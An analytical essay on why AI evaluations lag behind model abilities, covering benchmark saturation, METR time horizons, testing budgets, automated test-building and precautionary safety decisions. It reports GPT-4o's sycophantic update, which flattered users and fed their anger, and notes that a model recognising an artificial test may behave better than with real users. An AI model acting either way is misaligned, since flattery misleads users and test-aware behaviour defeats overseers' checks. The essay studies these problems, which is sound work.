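A test protects users only if someone runs it before a release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

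Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years. In December 2022 Perez and colleagues published the early tests of self-knowledge, along with questions that tested whether models repeated a user's opinions back to them. In October 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. Sycophancy is a tendency rather than an ability, but developers can miss it in the same way.

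OpenAI said that none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The standard test results looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update anyway. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Perez and colleagues' questions went 28 months without being adopted, and none of that time was spent inventing a method or writing the first tasks. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The testers' complaints show that people could sense the problem in advance, but the complaints were easier to overrule without a score to set against the favourable numbers.

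Adoption can be much faster, as it was for unprompted remarks about being tested, which took about seven months to reach a release report.

### How long a finished test lasts

While designers build a test, models keep improving. Suppose the hardest tasks a test can measure reliably take a person $H$ hours, the best model has a time horizon of $h$ hours, and horizons double every $D$ months. After $t$ months the best horizon will be $h \times 2^{t/D}$. Setting this equal to $H$ and solving for $t$ gives the time until the test runs out:

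$$t = D \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

METR's January 2026 task collection had a ceiling of about 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes on that collection, a third of the ceiling, or 1.58 doublings below it. METR's data gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With those doubling times, the formula predicts that models would reach the ceiling 208 or 141 days after Opus 4.5's release. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, 165 days after the release.

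The agreement is partly luck. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, that range alone means reaching the 16-hour ceiling could take anywhere from 52 to 327 days. The ceiling is also approximate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and the interval for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

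The systematic errors in human times that ErnestScribbler examined don't affect the test's life, because if every time is wrong by the same factor, $H$ and $h$ change together. Uneven difficulty does affect it. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a test with a 30-minute ceiling could have a much shorter life than the formula predicts. Between 30 minutes and the longest tasks METR had, the formula's assumption is close to right.

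The doubling time can also change. A research team built a separate test of what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the team predicted that horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, released in 2026, was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. Because Astra came close to saturating the test, the team could say with confidence only that the figure was roughly between 8 minutes and an hour, though even 8 minutes is above the level forecast for 2028.

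Building time comes out of a test's life. If the work takes $B$ months and the best model has a horizon of $h$ when it starts, the test remains useful after publication for

$$D \log_2\frac{H}{h} - B$$

months. Take a starting horizon of 16 hours, a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) and six months of building:

| Useful life after publication | Longest tasks needed |
|---|---|
| None | 42 hours |
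| 6 months | 111 hours |
| 12 months | 291 hours |

A designer who starts with 40-hour tasks would therefore publish a test that is already out of date. For the test to stay useful for a year, each task would have to take a person more than seven working weeks. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would take about 29,000 hours of work, and even if everyone worked at once, it would take up more than seven weeks of the six months. Each doubling of the ceiling adds only another 4.3 months of use and roughly doubles the hours needed for the human baselines.

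Six months may be too low an estimate. METR wrote in January 2026 that it was working on raising its ceiling, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which lists eleven contributors, came out almost ten months later. At that doubling time, horizons grow about fivefold in ten months.

### Testing on a small budget

Longer tasks also cost more to run, because the model has to do more work. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) estimates from METR's data that doubling the time a task takes a human roughly doubles the cost of running a model on it. Bova then simulated what happens when evaluators can't afford a full test.

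In Bova's model, a full test covers every length from tasks on which the AI succeeds 90% of the time to tasks on which it succeeds 10% of the time. When money is short, evaluators drop the longest tasks first. Suppose the full test runs from $b$ to $u$ hours, with equally many tasks in each doubling of length. With a fraction $s$ of the full budget, the longest affordable task is

$$u' = su + (1-s)b$$

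If the shortest tasks cost almost nothing, cutting the budget to a tenth also cuts the longest task to a tenth of its length. Since $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$, the test loses about 3.3 doublings of task length. At the seven-month doubling time that Bova used, models take about 23 months to advance that far.

Whether evaluators then miss a dangerous ability depends on how they score the test. A common approach is to set a pass mark for the share of tasks solved, with harder tasks counting for more. The table shows a made-up test with one task of each length, taken by an agent with a nine-hour horizon.

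| Task length | Cost | Success rate | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 hours | 3 | 75% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 hours | 9 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 27 hours | 27 | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 81 hours | 81 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 121 | | | 5.4 |

Suppose a nine-hour horizon is the danger level, so evaluators set the pass mark at 5.4. With about a tenth of the money, they can afford only the first three tasks, which cost 13. An agent with a nine-hour horizon then scores 3.9 and appears safe. An agent would need a horizon of about 49 hours to reach 5.4 on those three tasks, so evaluators would detect the danger 2.4 doublings too late, or about 17 months at Bova's rate of growth. If they could afford only the first two tasks, the highest possible score would be 3, and they would never detect the ability.

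METR's method fits a curve to the success rates and finds where it crosses 50%. The three shorter tasks are enough for that, because their success rates of 90%, 75% and 50% still put the horizon at nine hours. Dropping the longest tasks makes the estimate less precise but doesn't lower it.

Bova's simulations showed the same contrast. They followed AI systems from 2025 to 2030, with a danger level of $2^{20}$ seconds of human work, or about 291 hours. The fitted curve detected the crossing on time even under large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late and was increasingly likely to miss it for the whole period.

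The simulation is an easy test of the fitted curve, since the simulated systems' success rates follow exactly the kind of curve that the method assumes. Real models' success rates have the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, and a curve fitted only to short tasks could put the 50% point in the wrong place. The method also needs some tasks that the model fails, and by May 2026 METR had too few of those for the best models.

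## Is the lag getting shorter?

Models now reach top scores on benchmarks quickly, which shortens a test's useful life, the time from its publication to its saturation. People who say that benchmarks are falling behind usually cite this speed, but useful life is separate from both the measurement lag and the replacement lag.

The delay before the first test of an ability, the time that test stays useful and the delay before a harder one replaces it can change in different directions. Suppose the first test of an ability that appeared in 2020 came out 12 months later and stayed useful for five years, and a harder one followed a month after that. Suppose that for an ability that appeared in 2026 the figures are two months, six months and nine months. Tests would then be coming out sooner after new abilities appear, but they would be wearing out faster and leaving a longer gap before a harder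 test.

### Time to the first test

Among the cases already dated, the average lag between an ability's appearance and the first benchmark or other reusable test for it seems to have more than halved between 2020 and 2023. For the abilities that GPT-3 showed in 2020, the lag was 10 months for writing programs and 47 months for persuasive writing, an average of about 28. For three abilities dated to GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, the average was 12 months. The lag was 9 months for situational awareness and 28 months for persuasive conversation, and it was −1 month for fixing bugs because the test came a month before the ability.

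The whole fall in the lag comes from persuasive writing. Without it, the 2020 figure is 10 months and the lag seems to have risen slightly. Even if the three abilities from 2023 were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about −25 to 49 months. A handful of cases that vary this much can't establish a trend in either direction.

There are more benchmarks than there used to be. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted many more tests of mathematics, programming and image understanding after 2023. But new tests tend to measure abilities that already have benchmarks. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier study in which they compared medical benchmarks with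 what clinicians wanted AI to do. They found no benchmarks for the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation.

### Why recent lags look short

Even a long list of cases would tend to show the lag falling, because a recent ability gets onto the list only if someone has already tested it. This is right truncation. Suppose lags are equally often 6 months and 30 months, and that this never changes. Someone who collects all the known cases today would find this:

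| When the abilities appeared | Lags on record | Average on record | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years ago | 6 and 30 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year ago | 6 months only | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 months ago | none | none | 18 months |

A graph of the recorded averages would show the lag falling by two thirds in two years, although the actual lag had not changed. The graph would leave out half of last year's abilities because they don't have a test yet.

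The same bias affects the newest cases here. Agents could rebuild simple programs about a year before MirrorCode tested that ability, and could write fixes that maintainers would accept at least five months before METR's review. Abilities this recent can only be in the record already if their lags were short. If another ability from mid-2025 takes as long to be tested as persuasive writing did, its lag won't enter the record until 2029.

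A fairer method is to measure the share of abilities that got a test within a fixed period, such as 12 months, counting every ability at least that old. In the example, this correctly gives half for both years. But the count has to include abilities that still have no test. Some of these are known, such as a model recognizing that it is being tested and acting on that without being prompted, but the count will miss any that nobody has noticed.

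Sorting the cases by test date avoids the problem only if abilities appear at a steady rate. If twice as many appeared 6 months ago as 30 months ago, today's new tests would include two with a 6-month lag for every one with a 30-month lag. The average lag would then be 14 months, instead of the 18 months a steady rate would give.

### How long tests last

There is far more evidence about saturation, which is usually described as happening faster and faster. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, notes that AI took five years to surpass people on the ImageNet image-recognition challenge, which began in 2010. Researchers considered GLUE, a language test from 2018, solved after one year. When Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath problems in November 2024, models solved 2% of them, and a month later OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%.

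Famous examples can support other trends too. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, lasted about two years, twice as long as GLUE. Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that GPQA, released at the end of 2023, also lasted about two years, even though reasoning models arrived during that time.

Ott and colleagues looked at far more tests. They collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, covering 947 tasks. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. For 654 that had enough results, the researchers used a clustering program to sort 1,079 curves of the best score over time:

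| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a late jump | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks, especially recent ones, quickly approach saturation. But they note that a curve can also flatten because the technology has stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. They rescaled each curve to its own highest result, so a test that researchers abandoned at 60% can look like one on which models reached 99%. Right truncation is also a problem, because the data end by mid-2022 and some of the newer tests with flat curves may not have had their late jump yet.

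Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation directly for 60 text benchmarks. They took the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on each benchmark and compared the difference with its standard error, $SE$, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

$$S = e^{-(s_1 - s_5)^2/SE^2}$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the top five models tie and close to 0 when their scores differ by much more than the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

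The "nearly half" in Akhtar and colleagues' summary depends on how they calculated the noise. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating, they treated a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88% on a 400-question test, treating it as 20 questions gives an index of 0.84 (high saturation), while using all 400 gives 0.03 (low saturation). When they tried the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index can also be high when the top models have similar low scores, even though a better model could still pull ahead.

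Their comparison of design features is therefore more useful than the overall count. Larger tests and tests curated by experts held up better. Part of the advantage of size is built into the formula, since the same two scores on a 10,000-question test give an index of 0.41. More questions do help to separate models with similar scores, but they don't stop models from reaching the top. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four tests were private. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

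A benchmark's age made little difference to whether it was saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. If the younger group was a year old on average and the remaining tests kept saturating at the same yearly rate, about 94% would be saturated after five years. So either new tests are saturating faster than the old ones did, or many saturated old tests were never in the sample. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with reasonably up-to-date results, and Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it.

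Deveci and Ataman studied 52 benchmarks that the three companies used and counted one as solved when a model reached 80%. By August 2025, models had solved 27. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, 8 from 2024, and 2 were older. Deveci and Ataman took this as a sign of rapid saturation and thought models could solve many of the rest within one or two years.

The pattern suggests that few tests stay unsolved for long, but it isn't evidence that tests are being solved sooner than before, because new tests are always overrepresented among the unsolved. If every test had always lasted exactly two years, all the tests unsolved in August 2025 would have dated from August 2023 or later, which is nearly what Deveci and Ataman found.

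Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, makes the boldest claim, that models now take only months to saturate tests meant to challenge them for years. It cites a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and a rise on OSWorld from about 12% to 66.3%. The OSWorld score was still about six points below the human score. The same chapter gives a longer estimate, that harder tests often remain useful for "only a few years".

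A model of how scores rise helps to show what could make tests wear out faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. If a model has capability $C$ and a benchmark has difficulty $D$, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is large when a test's questions are all about equally hard. Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes a capability gain of $4.4/\alpha$, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year. At that rate, their scores would rise from 10% to 90% in two years on a test with a slope of 4 and in one year on a test with a slope of 8.

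Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had risen roughly in a straight line. On that evidence, a test that covered the same range of difficulty and started equally far ahead of the models would have lasted as long in 2025 as a few years earlier. If tests now last less time, they must start closer to what models can already do or cover a narrower range of difficulty, or progress must have sped up since then. METR's shrinking doubling times suggest that it has.

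### Why fast saturation says little about new abilities

Every saturated benchmark measures an ability that already has a test. OSWorld came out 23 months before a model matched people on it, so its lag is −23 months. The lag would be the same whether models took another week or another ten years to reach 100%.

A benchmark can also saturate quickly for opposite reasons. It may have come late, when models could already do most of it, as with MirrorCode's easier tasks. Or it may have come early enough to show models failing, then saturated because they improved fast. Statistics on benchmark lifespans count both as short lives, so they don't distinguish late tests from timely ones.

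Faster progress reduces the lead that designers can plan for. If they need a year to build a test for an ability they expect in two years, they would publish it a year early. If the ability arrives after one year instead, they have no lead. This affects only abilities for which somebody has already started building a test.

### Time to a replacement

Replacement lags are harder to find, because few people announce the date on which a test stopped being useful. These are approximate:

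| Test | Ran short of hard tasks | Replacement | Replacement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2019 | SuperGLUE, 2019 | under a year |
| GPQA | end of 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, early 2025 | most of a year early |
| METR's original tasks | December 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | about 6 weeks |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | May 2026 | METR's update, November 2026 | just over 6 months |
| Public cybersecurity tests | end of 2025 | Irregular's benchmark, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

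The two METR rows are the best comparison because the same organisation was replacing the same kind of test. Its lag grew from weeks to months, but two replacements are too few to show a trend, and the second was a much larger job.

Starting work on a replacement before a test runs out does not guarantee that it will be ready in time. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that METR was already building longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for even longer ones, three months before the enlarged set reached its limit.

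Such a gap also hides how fast models are improving. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR couldn't put a firm upper limit on Claude Opus 4.6's abilities, so nobody could tell whether the previous few months' apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Benchmark designers need to know the rate of improvement to decide how hard the next test should be.

### The dispute over whether benchmarks can keep up

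In 2024 Apollo Research expected the shortage of good safety tests to get worse unless people put more effort into it. A more capable model can do more things, so there is more to test. Its abilities are also more complex, and questions and answers are no longer enough to test a model that works as an agent. Apollo Research also expected test results to start costing companies money, for example by delaying a release, and companies may then attack unwelcome tests or challenge them in court. It thought that more money, people and time could close the gap, but that people would make high-stakes decisions without waiting for better tests.

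A METR researcher, giving a personal view in April 2026, was more pessimistic. The researcher thought that if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed over 80% of METR's tasks. It had also reached the top of Anthropic's own tests for whether it could automate an entry-level researcher's job, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers, who said it couldn't. The METR researcher expected harder benchmarks to keep getting more expensive and feared that models would saturate some before anyone had finished building them.

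Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, accept most of these facts but are less worried. Adamczewski expects costs to rise, but he thinks knowing what AI can do will become more valuable too, and that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would be in great demand. Burnham speaks of "a golden age of benchmarking". He says the share of our questions that we can answer with benchmarks may be falling, but the amount we learn from them is growing. He also thinks a benchmark is still very useful even if models score 100% on the day it is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

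Burnham suggests coping with slow benchmark building by releasing small trial versions early and moving on if models pass them. He argues that as long as there is a practical task that an AI system can't do after half a day of help, somebody can make a benchmark out of it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) concedes that it no longer works to build benchmarks from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in a few hours and do better than AI. The newsletter proposes giving up at least one of these features. In one informal example, Epoch AI's staff labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%.

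Part of this disagreement is about what benchmarks are for. A company that wants to show a model is too weak to be dangerous needs a test the model fails, so a saturated test is useless for that. Someone who wants to know what the model can do still learns something from the same result. Both sides can therefore cite MirrorCode, which was mostly solved at release. The METR researcher also grants that once models really are dangerous, no accurate test could be reassuring. A benchmark that stops ruling out danger because models have become dangerous is working properly.

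They do disagree on facts about money. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of the tasks needed grows about sevenfold a year, and so does the cost of timing people on them. Burnham suggests treating benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. For tests of this kind, a fixed percentage would be enough only if revenue also grew sevenfold a year. Other tests avoid this expense. Epoch AI uses unsolved mathematics problems, which have no human time to measure, and according to its newsletter, one person can still make an interesting visual benchmark in a week.

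Whether the lag shortens also depends on who pays for new tests. Adamczewski's argument holds only if people who benefit from a test will fund it, but Apollo Research saw little incentive to do so as long as most testing was voluntary. Its director, Hobbhahn, told Pillay that companies sometimes cover the cost of running outside tests, but not the far greater cost of developing them.

AI might speed up the building of benchmarks. When pressed for a figure, Adamczewski guessed that it made his own work twice as fast, though he said that people are bad at estimating this. But according to Newsroom America, a METR study from November 2026 suggested that AI might also be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If both figures were right and held generally, models would advance as far while a test is being built as they did before. AI also can't speed up some steps, such as waiting for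 a person to finish a month-long task.

AI helps least with choosing the tasks. Burnham says that models lack taste in problems, and he estimated that it would be six months to three years before one could build a whole benchmark on request. Models designed evaluations for the November update, but METR's staff found none of them useful, which suggests that models couldn't yet do this.

### What would settle it

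Most published records give only a benchmark's release date. If designers also recorded when they began work, researchers could see whether building times are falling and whether AI is responsible. Researchers could also apply one saturation rule to every benchmark each month to see whether tests from 2026 have shorter lives than tests from 2022 had. They would need to count tests that are still useful as having lasted "at least" their current age, because leaving them out would make recent lives look too short.

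Ho and colleagues' scale could track how far the hardest benchmarks are ahead of the best models. In 2025 the benchmarks were still well ahead, though Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new tests, on which no model has yet done well. If the gap shrinks while spending on benchmarks grows, the optimists are wrong that money is enough. Apollo Research's warning about the number and difficulty of tests would be much less convincing if the gap held steady, at least for abilities that people already know how to test.

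Anyone can check the METR researcher's forecast in mid-2027. It will be wrong if the best models still clearly fail even one benchmark from 2026 or earlier that covers a dangerous ability, provided that the testers tried hard to get the models to succeed.

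## How to shorten the lag, and how to decide without a test

Nobody can start building a test until somebody has noticed the ability, so the search for unknown abilities comes first.

### Searching for abilities nobody has named

People usually discover new abilities by trying things, as GPT-3's first users did. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, give that job to a model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model. The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then goes round a loop:

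1. The scientist reads a random sample of the archive and proposes a new kind of task, written as a short program with instructions, several examples and a way to score the answers.
2. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success counts as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness, and the task joins the archive.

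With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each, while a GPQA question cost roughly 2,000 times as much. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online. It failed when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", because it didn't replace "dog".

An ability found this way already has a test, since the scientist wrote one to find it. The researchers also ran all 1,330 tasks unchanged on Llama 3 8B, a weaker model. Anyone could do the same with older models to see when each ability appeared.

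The tests are of mixed quality. People whom the researchers recruited judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, so about one in thirteen was not. They also marked GPT-4o's answers, which allowed a comparison with the automatic marking. If $P$ is the share of automatic passes that people agreed with, and $R$ is the share of answers people accepted that also passed automatically, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

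The result was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic marking was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on very difficult tasks, where a surprising success would matter most.

One of the published successes, which Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, shows the problem. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three drawings that, taken literally, no object fits. The front view is a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle, so it is 7 units tall, but the side view is 5 units tall. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid with a height of 3 units and a total height of 5.

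The results also depend on which model does the searching. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the search found 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as with GPT-4o in both roles. Some were much odder, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. After 5,000 rounds of GPT-4o's own search, about a fifth of its proposals were still new. All the tasks were single exchanges of text, so these experiments couldn't have revealed that an agent could work alone for hours. Someone also has to notice an important ability in a list of a thousand or more tasks, many of them in familiar areas such as code and mathematics.

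A developer can also look at how people already use a model. Anthropic's Clio uses a model to summarise users' conversations and group similar ones, so staff can see unexpected uses without reading anyone's chats. More recently, Anthropic ran a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people. A similar analysis of GPT-3 in July 2020 would probably have shown people asking for code.

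Usage data can't show an ability until people use the model, so this method can shorten a lag but not make it negative. Requests for a task also don't prove that the model can do it, as GPT-3's early code showed. The method would probably have missed GPT-3's skill at multi-step arithmetic, because users who didn't know the right prompt would mostly have seen the model fail.

### Building ahead of the ability

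Once an ability has a name, designers can try to publish a test for it before any model has that ability, as with SWE-bench and OSWorld. They have to guess how far beyond current models the test should be.

Suppose a team in November 2026 wanted a test ready by the time models could do a month's work. Starting from a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours in

$$3.6 \times \log_2\frac{167}{40} \approx 7.4 \text{ months}$$

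METR spent almost ten months on its latest set of tasks. At that pace, the team would have needed to begin in early September. If the team began in November, it would have to aim for tasks that take more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to publish before models could do half of them.

A wrong guess matters less when a task's difficulty can be adjusted. A program that writes addition problems can produce three-digit sums or 300-digit sums, and a computer can compute the answers. Designers can raise the difficulty when models pass one level, so there is almost no replacement lag. MirrorCode's designers could do something similar by choosing larger programs to copy.

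When a harder setting fails, it is usually because it makes the task longer without testing anything new. Adding 300-digit numbers takes the same method as adding three-digit ones, with more steps, and a model that can run a calculator can do both equally easily. Comparisons with people also remain expensive, because someone has to test people at each new level.

Unsolved problems, which Epoch AI uses in mathematics, need no human timings, and models can't have memorised their solutions. They have other drawbacks:

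- A model scores zero until it solves one, so several models of very different ability can all get the same score.
- Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. Some are open only because few people have tried them.
- The solution becomes public once someone publishes it, so each problem works as a test only once.
- Someone has to be able to check a proposed solution, which limits the method to fields such as mathematics.

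Unsolved problems are therefore good for showing that models have passed a very high level and poor for tracking how they got there.

### Releasing a small pilot first

Greg Burnham's advice at Epoch AI was to release small trial versions early and move on if models pass them. This can work because it takes few tasks to find out whether an ability is roughly there. If a model fails all of $n$ independent tasks, then with 95% confidence its true success rate is below

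$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tasks, all failed | Success rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Twenty failures are enough to show that a model is far from solving half of such tasks. If a pilot takes one month to build and the full benchmark takes ten, the first public measurement comes nine months sooner, though the date of the first reliable benchmark doesn't change.

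The calculation assumes that the tasks are sound and represent the whole ability, but a test made in a month may not meet either condition. Even SWE-bench Verified kept many flawed tasks after careful checking. If two tasks out of ten are broken, a perfect model can score only 80%. Ten tasks from one person's job may also share a quirk that makes a model fail all of them, which is much weaker evidence than ten independent failures. A low score on a pilot is therefore a reason to read the failed attempts before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

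### Letting models write the tests

Anthropic has released two tools that automate much of the testing of how models behave. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing any tool results, and a judge model scores the conversation. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, such as flattery, and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs.

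Both tools are better suited to measuring a model's tendencies than its skills. A tool like Bloom could turn a vague complaint, such as the one OpenAI's testers made about the flattering GPT-4o, into a measurement early enough to act on it. But someone has to name the behaviour first, and a model that recognises the scenario as artificial may behave better than it would with real users.

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI guessed that AI made his own work on tests of ability twice as fast. The saving on a whole benchmark would be smaller, because AI speeds up only some of the steps. Suppose a benchmark takes ten months, six for writing and checking tasks and four for waiting while people complete long ones. Doubling the speed of the writing and checking would cut the total to seven months, and doing that part instantly would cut it to four.

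In November 2026, METR asked AI models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the results. Accounts of the outcome differ. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also writes that none was good enough for METR to use, but quotes METR's ratings, in which Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

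The first account describes a plain failure, while the second describes a near miss after a year of fast improvement. The second is probably closer to the truth, because it is in METR's own words and the first is a paraphrase. But a borderline acceptable design doesn't shorten the lag if nobody wants to use it. METR also had only a few tasks that required judgement, so it is hard to predict how soon models will get better at such tasks.

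### Getting more out of a saturated test

When every leading model gets the same questions right, and so the same score, the models may still differ in how they reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether transcripts of their work can show which model is stronger.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each half-year, they treated a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict how well the newer models would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only those models' correct answers to the saturated ones. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, with questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

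| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Comparing two models' transcripts at a time | 0.26 |
| Counting simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Scoring each transcript separately | 1.01 |
| Converting each transcript into numbers that represent its text | 1.01 |
| Assuming each new model equals the average older one | about 1.4 |

Comparing transcripts in pairs, with a language model as the judge, cut the error by a factor of 5.3 compared with the assumption in the last row. It was the only method that did significantly better than that assumption. But the assumption is a weak baseline, because new models are usually better than the average of their predecessors, and even a straight line through past results would allow for that. The factor of 5.3 therefore overstates how much the transcripts add to what people could have predicted without them.

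Outsiders may also be unable to see the most useful part of the models' output, their written reasoning. When the researchers removed it, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Companies often hide this reasoning in their closed models, so the main test relied mostly on open ones.

Pairwise comparison did worse on older models. In science and mathematics it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten half-years tested. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, when the only models available for comparison were of an older type. Failing on a new kind of model is a serious weakness for anyone worried about measurement lag. The method is more useful for comparing models of a familiar kind while a harder test is being built. Because it needs no new tasks, it might have given an immediate rough ranking during the six months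 in 2026 when METR had no reliable way to measure the strongest models.

### Acting as if the ability were there

When a company has to decide about a model before any of these methods can give an answer, it can protect against an ability without knowing whether the model has it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which adds security against theft of the model and measures to stop people using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists similar decisions by OpenAI, for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and by Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The companies couldn't determine whether these models were dangerous.

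A simple sum explains why this can be reasonable. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the ability, $L$ the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and $c$ the cost of the safeguards. Using them is worthwhile if

$$pL > c$$

If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, they are worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 2%. The company only needs to know whether $p$ is above 2%, not its exact value.

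A precautionary decision takes very little time if the safeguards already exist. It can't help with an ability nobody has thought of, and it works only as long as the company has stronger safeguards ready for the next level. It also provides no evidence about the model. If someone dated an ability from the first model released under Level 3, they would be recording when Anthropic became cautious, and the date could be too early.

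### Asking the staff

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of research ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes the threshold as whether the model could take over the whole job of a junior researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 met it.

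METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's key question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 respondents would have chosen it if they had each put the chance at 40%, so it is almost no help to a company deciding whether $p$ is above 2%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

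At first, five of the 16 chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. One of the five never answered directly, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one unknown. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct it.

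The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
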